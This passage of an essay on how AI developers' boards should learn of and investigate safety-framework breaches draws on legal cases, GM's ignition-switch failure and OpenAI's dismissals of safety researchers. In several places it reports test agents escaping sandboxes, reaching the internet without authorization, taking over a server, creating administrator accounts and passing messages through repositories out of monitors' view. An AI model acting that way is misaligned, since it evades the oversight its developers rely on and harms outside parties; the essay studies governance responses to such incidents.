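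A single skipped test that caused no harm might have led only to a warning and a reminder. A second within a year moves the response up a level, so the committee orders an investigation on Tuesday 13 April. After five weeks, the investigators find that the company's schedule allowed only two days between completing each model and distributing it to staff, which was too short for a four-day test. The team leader had pointed this out in October, and a vice president had replied that the dates would not move. The company changes the schedule and sets its systems to block access to each model until its test report is signed. If the company had disciplined the team leader and kept the schedule, there would have been a third breach by summer.

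The committee also has to decide whom to tell. The skipped test harmed nobody and isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the 15-day reporting deadline doesn't apply. But in late March the company said publicly that it followed its framework for every model its staff used. The people who wrote that probably believed it, but the company now knows it was wrong, and repeating it could break the law. The committee therefore has the statement corrected at its 13 April meeting, without waiting for the investigation to end.

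If an outsider had been affected, waiting would have been worse. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI found the Australian activity in mid-August but did not notify Medicare until 10 September, because it wanted to give the government a full account. It used a general email address for the notice. Australia's prime minister called the incident "obviously unacceptable", and OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It handled the bushfire statistics incident much better, disclosing it about two days after discovering it, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI reveals another Australian government data breach caused by its AI agent*. In an early notice, a company can say that it is still finding out what happened.

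When the case closes, the file records which rule the team broke, what evidence the investigators read, what the company changed and why the committee was satisfied. It also lists the facts that would reopen the case, such as evidence that the model did something unlogged in that first week. An outside reviewer could then use the file to judge the decision a year later without relying on anyone's memory.

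### Objections

The first objection will be cost. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, which is a huge expense at a company of that size. Outside reviews also involve fees, legal work and interviews that take engineers away from their jobs, and Homewood and colleagues accept that they may cost too much for smaller developers. But periodic checks don't require continuous monitoring of everything. Comparing dates on a few dozen test reports each month needs one or two people and almost no computing power. Missing problems is expensive too. Since July OpenAI has rebuilt systems, begun a search of roughly 50 petabytes of data and paused some training and evaluation of its most capable models. Nobody can prove that a check in June would have prevented this, but it would have been worth trying unless it was very expensive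 or very unlikely to work.

Security is a better reason for caution. A reviewer who sees how a developer protects its models could leak the information or lose a laptop that contains it. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers all outside parties, so it is weak evidence of how dangerous reviewers are. They suggest remedies from other sensitive industries, such as vetting reviewers, making them read documents in a supervised room, and logging every file they open. Compliance reviewers can also do much of their work without access to the most valuable secrets, such as the model's weights, which the auditor in the example never needed.

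Secrecy is a bigger problem after a review is finished. Even in the comprehensive version that Homewood and colleagues suggest, the public would get only a summary, and readers outside the company couldn't judge what it left out. Board members could, because they are entitled to see the omitted material.

Reviewers may also go easy on the company that pays them, or examine only what it asks them to. Fortune reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine 7 to 13 July, a period that begins after the June alert and the server failure. Internal auditors depend on the company even more, and Schuett warns that senior managers can capture them. The safety committee can reduce this danger by choosing the auditors, setting their pay and agreeing their scope, so that the managers under review control none of these. The auditors may still be biased because they like their colleagues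 and want the company to do well, which is one reason to have outsiders check their work each year.

The most serious objection is that checking can turn into box-ticking. A team can always run its four-day test on time but use questions that last year's models could already answer, and compliance reviewers would still find it fully compliant. Directors might then worry less than they would have with no review. Rereading closed alerts and collecting near misses helps, because both deal with what models and people actually did. Reviewers should also list every clause in the framework that they could not test. For example, if the framework commits the company to pausing development "as appropriate", reviewers cannot determine whether it has complied, and they should tell the directors so instead of marking the clause as met.

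## Whose knowledge counts and how it reaches the board

All the facts about a breach can be available somewhere inside a company without any director knowing them. On the first view, the directors then have no duty to act. On the other three views, someone else may have to investigate, but the board still has to hear what that person finds.

### How a company comes to know something

US courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, a rule lawyers call imputation. The rule goes back to a 1909 Supreme Court case about a railroad. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains that managers could evade it by dividing an illegal scheme among so many employees that none of them knew enough to be guilty.

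The collective knowledge doctrine fills the gap by adding together what different employees know. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (Bownes, 1987). Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time by handing a teller several checks for less than $10,000 apiece. Banks had 15 days to report any cash transaction above $10,000, but this bank reported none of McDonough's until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communications. The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge as they divide work, and cannot plead innocence on the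 ground that nobody put the parts together.

The bank had a point, since failing to pass on a message is different from knowing what it says. But the jury also had to find that the bank acted willfully, either through one of its employees or through "flagrant organizational indifference". It could judge indifference by whether the bank had taught its staff the law, checked that they followed it and carried out its own policies. The case was also a poor test of the doctrine, because a former teller testified that one head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". On that evidence, the jury didn't need to combine what different employees knew. The law firm Covington (2026) writes that the doctrine has appeared only sporadically in later cases. Diamantis objects in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* that the law uses one test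 of knowledge for every corporation, whatever its size or industry.

Both rules attribute employees' knowledge to the company, but not the company's knowledge to its directors. The jury that convicted the Bank of New England acquitted the two head tellers charged alongside it. Similarly, a Delaware judge deciding whether a director acted in bad faith has to ask what that director saw.

Under a collective test, which adds together what all employees know, OpenAI knew by 5 July 2026 about the message board, the unauthorized internet access, the takeover of the server and the reported complaints about monitoring. There is no public sign that any one person knew all of this, or that any director knew any of it. A court might combine the employees' knowledge against the company, although it is unclear whether it would do so in a civil case about a safety framework. It could not use that combined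 knowledge to find that the chair of the safety committee had ignored a warning.

### Eleven years at General Motors

In February 2014 General Motors began recalling cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, because a light bump to the key could turn the ignition from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. GM at first linked the defect to at least 13 deaths. Insurance Journal's *GM Directors Off the Hook* (2015) reports that by June 2015 the defect was blamed for more than 100.

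The board and the chief executive, Mary Barra, hired Anton Valukas of the law firm Jenner & Block to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents, as he told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014). They found that different people had held different pieces:

| Who | When | What they knew | What went wrong |
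|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer who approved the switch | 2002 | It was far below GM's specification | He told nobody, and in 2006 he approved a changed switch under the same part number |
| Engineers reviewing the Cobalt | 2004–05 | Cars were stalling while moving | They did not realize that this also disabled the airbags |
| Staff looking at crashes | From 2007 | Airbags were failing to open in Cobalts | They did not connect this with the switch, although people outside GM did so that year |
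| In-house lawyers | From October 2010 | A report on a crash claim warned of failed airbags and punitive damages | The warning did not reach the board |
| The board | February 2014 | The switch had a problem | The directors had heard nothing earlier |

Because the engineers thought of the stalls as an inconvenience, they debated whether a repair was worth the money. GM had a committee of engineers from across the vehicle so that somebody would recognize when a fault in one part affected another, but it did not help here (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). When GM's investigators later asked the engineer who had approved the switch, he told them he had never changed it. The investigators learned otherwise in 2013, when an expert working for a lawyer who was suing GM compared two switches. Even then, GM's recall committee did not immediately hear about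 the deaths and waited several more months (MPR News, 2014, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*).

The directors had no dependable way to hear about any of this. No single board committee was responsible for vehicle safety, and no rule required the legal or engineering departments to report serious defects to the board. The directors received many reports, but the ones on lawsuits did not mention the switch or the airbags. Employees called it the "GM salute" when someone avoided responsibility by crossing their arms and pointing at other people. These findings appear in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2015), in which shareholders sued the directors because they had not known.

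Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed his decision in 2016. The law firm Morris James, in *Court Of Chancery Explores Risk Management Duties*, concluded that a generally weak system for managing risk does not by itself make directors liable. The Race to the Bottom's *The Management Friendly Nature of Delaware Courts* criticized the ruling for letting directors keep a structure that did not bring such information to them. Glasscock's decision came four years before *Marchand*, and shareholders might do somewhat better today. But GM's board, unlike Blue Bell's, received regular reports about risk, so a court could still find that it had tried to monitor risk.

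The Center for Auto Safety (2014) disputed the report's account, telling Valukas that he had omitted documents showing that GM's highest managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. His firm had worked for GM before, and Senator Richard Blumenthal called the result "the best report money can buy". If the critics are right, some people at the top understood the danger and the problem was partly concealment. Appointing someone to collect scattered facts would not fix that part of the problem, so a company also needs a way for bad news to reach the board without going through managers who might withhold it.

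### The test in India

The earliest known case of this kind at an AI developer dates from 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to review models before release. Microsoft then tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the joint board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The article summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it.

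If the account is accurate, this was a breach, and a director found out by luck. The New Yorker's reporters drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that users in India seemed to have encountered the Bing chatbot months before its public launch. That supports the claim that a test took place but does not address whether it was approved. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations.

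The accounts also leave Altman's role unclear. Madhyamam states that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against it. Perhaps staff gave the advice and never learned that Microsoft had gone ahead, in which case Altman had nothing to tell the directors. If he did know about the test, he did not tell them something they needed to know.

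Adding up employees' knowledge would not have helped much here, because many of the people who knew worked for Microsoft. A developer that lets a partner release its models should make the partner promise to notify the developer's safety committee of any unapproved release. OpenAI's directors were not well informed about the company's own products either. Helen Toner, another director at the time, said the board learned of ChatGPT's 2022 launch from Twitter (Bloomberg, *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter*, 2024).

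### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). A week later the three researchers published a four-page letter addressed to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

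The dismissals followed a search for a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. It also reports that security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal.

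OpenAI says its investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company told NPR they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. In a statement reprinted by The Indian Express (2026), its research leaders wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company generally keeps employment matters private.

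The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which it was his job to do. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He had sent Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, but says he removed the company's secrets and had permission to discuss it. Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the company to remove that access, and she says she reported her mistake at once. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source for any confidential material.

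There is some support for each side's account. OpenAI had reason to look for a leak, and disappearing messages make it harder to prove guilt or innocence. While still employed, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, which suggests the company tolerated open criticism, at least for a time. But the researchers say they received no written explanation, and OpenAI has not said publicly what each of them did. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which leaves the stated reason for her dismissal unclear. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can enforce a real rule against people it would have forgiven if they had been less troublesome.

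### What the safety committee should ask

The replies that OpenAI published came from its research leaders and spokespeople. If the Safety and Security Committee has looked into the dismissals, it has not said so publicly. It should look into them, because neither management's denials nor the researchers' repeated claims can settle a complaint about management's conduct. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty members of Congress asked Altman on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November.

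The committee can deal with the warnings without first deciding why the company dismissed the people who gave them. In their letter, the researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with others in the field. OpenAI says it agrees, so the committee can ask for signed contracts and dates. OpenAI has since said it ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

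To judge the dismissals, the committee needs the file of the leak inquiry, not just a summary by the people who ran it. It should read the information policy as it stood when each researcher allegedly broke it, along with any permission Balesni received. It should find out whether other employees used Signal with outside evaluators and kept their jobs, and whether the three researchers had complained about anyone who chose to dismiss them. It should also hear from the researchers. Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a board member before OpenAI dismissed him. That director is a potential witness and should take no part in the decision.

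If the file contains proof of a serious leak, the committee can tell staff that it has read the evidence and supports the dismissals, without publishing any secrets. If managers enforced a vague policy only against critics, the company should offer the researchers their jobs back and the committee should find out who made that choice. The evidence may well be inconclusive, since some of the messages are gone, in which case the committee should admit that and write clearer rules.

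*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the researchers asking for clear rules about working with outside groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic offers a usable example, which an engineer can follow without guessing. When it gave METR's staff access similar to its own employees' in October, it told employees to share information with them except in listed categories, such as model architectures.

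Employees may stop reporting safety concerns. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise them. To limit this, the company could show the committee's chair any proposal to dismiss someone who has raised a safety concern in the past year. The chair would have two days to ask questions but could not veto the dismissal, because a veto could let an employee who had leaked secrets protect himself by filing a complaint.

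### Four ways to reach the board

Companies can improve how warnings reach the board in several ways, each suited to a different failure. The table gives a judgment of how much each would have helped directors learn of three problems in time.

| Remedy | GM's ignition switch | OpenAI's message board | Emails about weak monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the safety committee | Unlikely, since few people saw a safety problem | Unlikely, since staff let the test go on | Likely, if the employees trusted it |
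| A safety officer whom only the board can dismiss | Possible, with access to every department's records | Possible, with access to closed alerts | Likely, if the officer saw the emails |
| A duty to pass on reports unfiltered | Likely once the lawyers had their warnings | Possible, if the duty covered the June alert | Likely |
| Exit interviews by directors | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if one of the employees had left in time |

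Direct access to the board helps an employee who knows that something is wrong and cannot get managers to act. It would probably have helped the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives more than SB 53's internal channel, through which a report can take three months to reach directors. It does little for an engineer who sees only one harmless-looking part of a larger problem.

Access to the board is of little use to employees who risk punishment for using it. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that he sent the board a memo about the risk of foreign espionage after a major security incident, and that human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he disputes the allegation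 and says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The claim about the warning rests on his word, but a developer can easily prevent such warnings by stating in its policies that any employee may write to the safety committee about anything, including secrets, without asking a manager.

The committee also needs a member who can understand what employees tell it. OpenAI's committee gained one in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

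Unlike direct access, a safety officer can gather scattered facts. In June 2026, such an officer could have considered the message board and the unauthorized internet access together and asked whether the sandboxes worked. Executives could not remove the officer to stop the questions, whereas OpenAI's leadership chooses the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can remove them.

GM's experience is a warning against relying on independence alone. In October 2010 it created a chief risk officer who reported to a committee of directors, and the committee heard that priority risks would go directly to the board or one of its committees. That same month, GM's lawyers received the first of the reports about failed airbags. The board heard nothing about the switch for more than three years. GM later abolished the committee and gave the risk officer's job to its general auditor. The lawyers' files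 did not reach the risk officer, despite the officer's title and reporting line. A developer's safety officer should therefore have the right to read any log, alert or complaint without asking the team that produced it.

A duty to pass on reports unfiltered addresses the risk that summaries omit important findings. Star's directors in Australia, for example, received a summary of KPMG's findings that left out the deficiencies. To keep the volume down, the duty could apply only to written safety warnings that an executive has decided not to act on. The executive would forward the warning unedited within two days and could add a reply. Most executives reject few enough warnings for a committee to read them all, and if an executive rejected a great many, the committee would have reason to ask why. Under this rule, OpenAI's directors would have received both the employees' emails and the executives'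 answer.

Exit interviews reach people who no longer have a job to lose, though they may still have money at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up equity to be free to criticize the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The same article counted eight recent departures of people known for their concerns about AI safety. A director who had spoken to all eight could have noticed whether they described the same problem, a pattern that managers handling one resignation at a time might have missed or preferred not to see. The interviews should be confidential. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the inquiry into Altman's conduct in 2023 and 2024 gave employees no confidential way to share information.

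Exit interviews come late, but they are the only one of the four remedies that reaches people after the company has dismissed them. Directors should therefore offer one to everyone who leaves a safety team, including anyone management accuses of misconduct. If a director had met Korbak, Balesni and Wang in the week after their dismissal, the committee could have asked for the leak inquiry's file before either side made its case on social media.

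## How strong a warning must be

Once a warning reaches someone who can order an inquiry, they must decide whether it justifies the cost. The law describes how strong a warning must be in phrases like "credible evidence" and "reason to suspect", which careful people can interpret very differently. Comparing the cost of an inquiry with what it is likely to save gives a rough numerical threshold.

### The threshold

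The comparison needs four quantities:

- **p**, the chance that a serious breach has occurred, given the warning;
- **L**, the loss if nobody finds the breach;
- **r**, the share of that loss that an inquiry would avert;
- **C**, the cost of the inquiry.

If the company does nothing, its expected loss is p × L. If it holds an inquiry, it pays C for certain and still expects to lose p × L × (1 − r). The inquiry is cheaper when p × L × r is greater than C, or equivalently, when p is greater than C ÷ (L × r).

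To use invented figures, suppose an inquiry costs $2 million, an undiscovered breach would cost $2 billion, and the inquiry would avert a quarter of that loss. If there is a breach, the inquiry saves $500 million on average. It is therefore worth holding whenever the chance of a breach exceeds 0.4%, so even a director who is 99% sure that nobody broke a rule should order it.

The formula adapts one that American judges use to decide whether someone was negligent. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1947 that liability depends on whether a precaution costs less than the injury multiplied by its probability (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*). The extra term r is needed because an inquiry often comes too late to prevent all of the harm.

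The loss, L, has to include harm to outsiders. If L counted only the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, $1 million, a $2 million inquiry would not be worth its cost even if a breach were certain.

Waiting for better evidence raises p but usually lowers r. Suppose waiting two weeks would raise the chance of a breach from 14% to 28% but reduce the share of the loss that an inquiry would avert from 25% to 10%. Multiplying p by r gives 3.5% now and 2.8% in two weeks, so the inquiry would be worth less even though the directors would be surer that they needed it. In the Hugging Face case, an inquiry that began on 28 June might have prevented the intrusion, but one that began on 14 July could only have helped with the aftermath.

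### Two weak signals

Suppose 1% of a developer's test runs involve a serious breach. An alert sounds in 80% of those runs and in 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 runs, 100 involve a serious breach, and the alert sounds in 80 of them. It also sounds in 495 of the other 9,900. When the alert sounds, the chance of a serious breach is therefore 80 in 575, or about 14%.

Many people would guess 80% because they confuse the chance of an alert when there is a breach with the chance of a breach when there is an alert. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, asked undergraduates to judge how likely a suspect was to be guilty. The students made more errors that favored the prosecution when given conditional probabilities, and more that favored the defense when given percentages. To help directors understand an alert, a safety team should probably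 just give them the counts.

Suppose another team notices a second signal that is as strong as the alert and independent of it. It would appear in 64 of the 80 runs with a breach and about 25 of the 495 harmless ones. When both signals are present, the chance of a breach is 64 in 89, or about 72%.

If each team knows only about its own signal, each would estimate a 14% chance of a breach and could reasonably conclude that there probably wasn't one. A board that received both signals would estimate 72%. The company can therefore miss a probable breach even if nobody hides anything or makes a mistake. Some people at General Motors were in a similar position, since one group knew about the stalling and another knew about the airbags.

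The 72% assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that among harmless runs, and among runs with a breach, one signal is no more common when the other is present. If both teams are reading the same log entry, the second signal adds nothing and the chance stays at 14%. Many cases fall in between. For example, harmless hacking tests might trigger both signals, so that 40% of the harmless runs with the first signal also have the second. Of the 262 runs with both signals, 64 would then be breaches, or 24%.

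OpenAI's warning signs in May and June 2026 overlapped because both teams had seen agents using the same message board, so treating the signs as independent would exaggerate the danger. The employees' emails about weak monitoring came from a different source and would probably have added more evidence.

A company's record matters as well. If 5% rather than 1% of runs involved a breach, the first alert alone would mean a 46% chance that a breach had occurred. A safety committee should therefore take an alert more seriously when it comes from a team that has skipped tests before.

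### A cheap look first

With these figures, the 0.4% threshold looks far too low. Even before any alert, a run has a 1% chance of involving a breach, so the company would have to spend $2 million investigating every run. The threshold is this low because the calculation uses a $2 billion loss for every undiscovered breach, as if each ended in disaster. Most would probably end like the skipped four-day test, with no loss. If one breach in a hundred leads to a $2 billion disaster and the rest cost nothing, the average loss is $20 million.

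The thresholds then depend on the kind of inquiry, as the table shows for an r of 0.25:

| Average loss from an undiscovered breach | Preliminary inquiry costing $20,000 | Full investigation costing $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.4% | 40% |
| $2 billion | 0.004% | 0.4% |

At an average loss of $20 million, one signal (14%) justifies a preliminary inquiry but not a full investigation, and two independent signals (72%) justify both. The lower row applies to breaches much more likely to end in disaster, where even a slight suspicion can justify going straight to a full investigation.

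The table overstates the value of the preliminary inquiry, because an inquiry averts a loss only if somebody acts on the result. But even if it averted just 2% of the loss, the threshold would be 5%, well below 14%.

A preliminary inquiry also changes p, the chance that a breach occurred. Suppose the inquiry detects breaches as reliably as the second signal did. Finding evidence of a breach then raises p from 14% to 72%, and finding none lowers it to about 3%. Fully investigating all 575 alerts would cost $1.15 billion. Making a preliminary inquiry into each, and fully investigating only the 89 that still looked bad, would cost about $190 million. This would miss 16 of the 80 breaches, and on these figures catching those would have saved about $80 million. That loss is much smaller than the reduction in investigation costs, but the remaining 3% chance of a breach is a reason for someone else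 to reread the closed files.

### Judging with hindsight

After a disaster, people tend to think that the earlier warning was strong enough. Kamin and Rachlinski tested this on 76 Stanford undergraduates, who listened to a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge. The city could employ an operator in winter, for $100,000 a year, to prevent a flood that would cost $1 million. The participants had to decide whether the yearly chance of such a flood exceeded 10%.

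Some listeners heard the story as a planning hearing before the bridge's first winter, and 24% of them (6 of 25) would have hired the operator. The others heard it as a trial after a flood, and 56.9% (29 of 51) decided that the city should have hired one. In some of the trial recordings, the judge warned listeners about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes. This made almost no difference. Of those who heard the warning, 56% found against the city, compared with 57.7% of those who did not.

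These were students deciding alone, but professionals make similar errors. In *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors' liability* (2020), Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues gave 1,729 insolvency specialists, mostly lawyers, a case about a chief executive's plan to rescue a failing company. In the second of two experiments, those who did not know the outcome put the chance of bankruptcy at 34%, while those who knew the company had gone bankrupt put it at 42%. The specialists also thought worse of the plan when they knew it had failed. They held the chief executive more responsible in only one of the experiments, so that effect is less clear.

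Judges may resist hindsight better when deciding whether a suspicion was reasonable than when deciding whether someone was negligent. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, asked 900 American judges whether the police had enough grounds for a search. Judges who knew what the search had found ruled much like those who did not, although the knowledge distorted their estimates of what the search was likely to find. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 study in which knowing the outcome biased judges' findings of negligence. If this difference is real, a court might judge a board more fairly by asking whether it had grounds for an inquiry than by asking whether it was careless.

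Some of what looks like bias may be sound reasoning. A flood in a bridge's first winter is weak evidence that floods are common there. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for not systematically considering what an outcome can reveal about the earlier decision. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further. According to *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, he argues that the experimental evidence for hindsight bias is largely misguided.

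Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that their planning group may have been too relaxed, because people may underestimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff had never seen one of the company's tests end in a break-in at Hugging Face.

A dated note helps with both errors. Whoever decides whether to open an inquiry should write down the estimated chance of a breach, and the reasons for that estimate, before anyone knows the outcome. A court could then see what the directors believed at the time, and the company could check its own judgment. If staff give each case in a group a 5% chance of being a breach and 20% of them turn out to be breaches, their estimates are far too low.

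### Crying wolf

A low threshold can also produce so many reports that nobody notices the important ones. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this problem for banks that report suspected money laundering. In the model, the government fines a bank for laundering it failed to report but never for a false alarm, and a short report cannot convey everything the bank knows. As the fines rise, the bank reports transactions it finds less and less suspicious. Eventually it reports them all, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

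American figures fit the model. Banks' reports rose steeply between 1996 and 2004, while money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. This evidence is only suggestive, since prosecutors could have brought fewer cases for other reasons.

Evidence from Italy is mixed. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, found that banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then took action. The increase included high-quality reports. dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, examined the years after Italy told banks to rely more on their own judgment. They concluded that false alarms had probably increased and missed cases decreased. Both studies could be right, because a bank that files more reports will usually report more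 criminals and more innocent customers.

American banks and other financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury unit that receives them. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wants lighter rules, found that only about 4% of some 640,000 reports filed in 2017 led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

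Investigators seem to find the reports more useful than that. According to IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*, about 80% of the investigations the division opened had a suspicious activity report on the main subject. But only 11.7% of its investigations began with a bank filing of any kind, so the reports mostly help with people whom investigators already suspect for other reasons. FinCEN's own survey found that about nine in ten users valued the data, though FinCEN warns that the response rate was low. *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, found that there are no comprehensive government-wide figures on the results of such investigations.

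Even if the 4% figure is right, it does not prove that banks report too much. With a threshold of 0.4%, a company should expect the weakest cases it investigates to turn out harmless 249 times in 250. A long run of empty inquiries therefore does not show that the threshold is wrong. Directors should worry, however, if the engineers who conduct the inquiries have stopped reading carefully. C should include this loss of attention, which grows with every inquiry that the same few people handle.

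Takáts proposes lowering fines for missed cases and charging a fee for each report. An AI developer can take a step similar to lowering fines by punishing staff only for hiding a suspicion. Charging a fee would be a bad idea because engineers already have enough reasons not to report.

Automatic triggers can cause the same overload. American financial institutions filed roughly 167 million reports on large cash transactions in ten years, and GAO concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of unused reports without making the rest less useful to law enforcement. A safety committee could review its list of triggering events every year and drop those that have never led to action, unless they are rare but serious.

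### Who supplies the numbers

L and p are guesses. No developer has seen enough disasters to know the average loss from a breach, and a company can learn how often harmless runs trigger an alert only if someone checks the runs afterwards. C is also open to dispute. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes a survey in which banks said each report took them an average of 21.41 hours, compared with the regulator's estimate of 1.98 hours.

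The managers who know most about a test often have a deadline that an inquiry would push back. They can avoid the inquiry without lying, by choosing a low estimate of the loss. With two signals and an average loss of $20 million, a full investigation is worth $3.6 million and costs $2 million. If a manager halves the estimated loss to $10 million, which nobody could prove wrong, the formula values the investigation at only $1.8 million, less than it costs.

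The case for a preliminary inquiry is much harder to defeat by lowering the estimates. If the manager puts the chance of a breach at 5% instead of 14% and the average loss at $5 million instead of $20 million, the inquiry is still worth about $62,000, three times its cost. This is another reason to make preliminary inquiries nearly automatic and debate only whether to open full investigations.

Directors can ask for a range instead of a single figure, and get the estimates from someone who isn't responsible for meeting a release date that the estimates could delay. They can also ask whether the manager is confident that the chance of a breach is below the threshold of one in 250. If the manager says yes, the directors should ask how many of the last 250 such alerts anyone investigated.

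## Who should investigate and who should see the findings

A board can open an inquiry and still fail in its duty if it gives the work to the wrong people or asks them the wrong questions. In *Brewer v. Turner*, the court let the claim against the directors proceed even though they had hired a law firm. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI relied on its own staff, outside lawyers, a security company and two research groups, and its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. But apart from the public authorities now looking into the case, nobody independent of management is known to have examined why staff did not do more about the warnings in May and June.

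### Four possible investigators

Managers can start immediately and work faster than any outsider could. OpenAI says that in the first hours of 20 July its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. The company also published its technical report only 36 days after it disclosed its part in the intrusion. But managers who investigate an incident are often describing their own decisions. The technical report has only one sentence on the 27 June advice to let the test run continue, and it gives no reason for that advice. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report quotes essentially none of the models' reasoning and gives none of the employees' reasoning.

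A committee of directors with its own lawyers can question the chief executive and read the original emails, even if managers would prefer to summarize them. Lawyers are good at interviewing people and working out who knew what, but most could not interpret a log of an AI agent's actions. The committee may also have made mistakes itself. If the inquiry covers why the safety committee never required reports of sandbox escapes, directors from outside that committee should run it.

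Outside technical evaluators can interpret the logs, but the company must invite them and they see only what it agrees to show them. A public authority can demand documents, but it may wait a long time for them, as California did when, by the state's account, its subpoena produced little beyond public material. Authorities also seldom hear about a breach like the skipped four-day test, and a company that expects a penalty has reason to answer their questions narrowly.

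| Investigator | Independence | Technical skill | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Low | High | Full | Hours to weeks |
| Committee of directors with its own lawyers | Fairly high, unless its own conduct is in question | Low, unless it hires experts | Full in principle | Weeks to months |
| Outside technical evaluators | Moderate | High | Whatever the company agrees to | Days to weeks |
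| Public authority | High | Varies | Can compel disclosure, often after a fight | Months to years |

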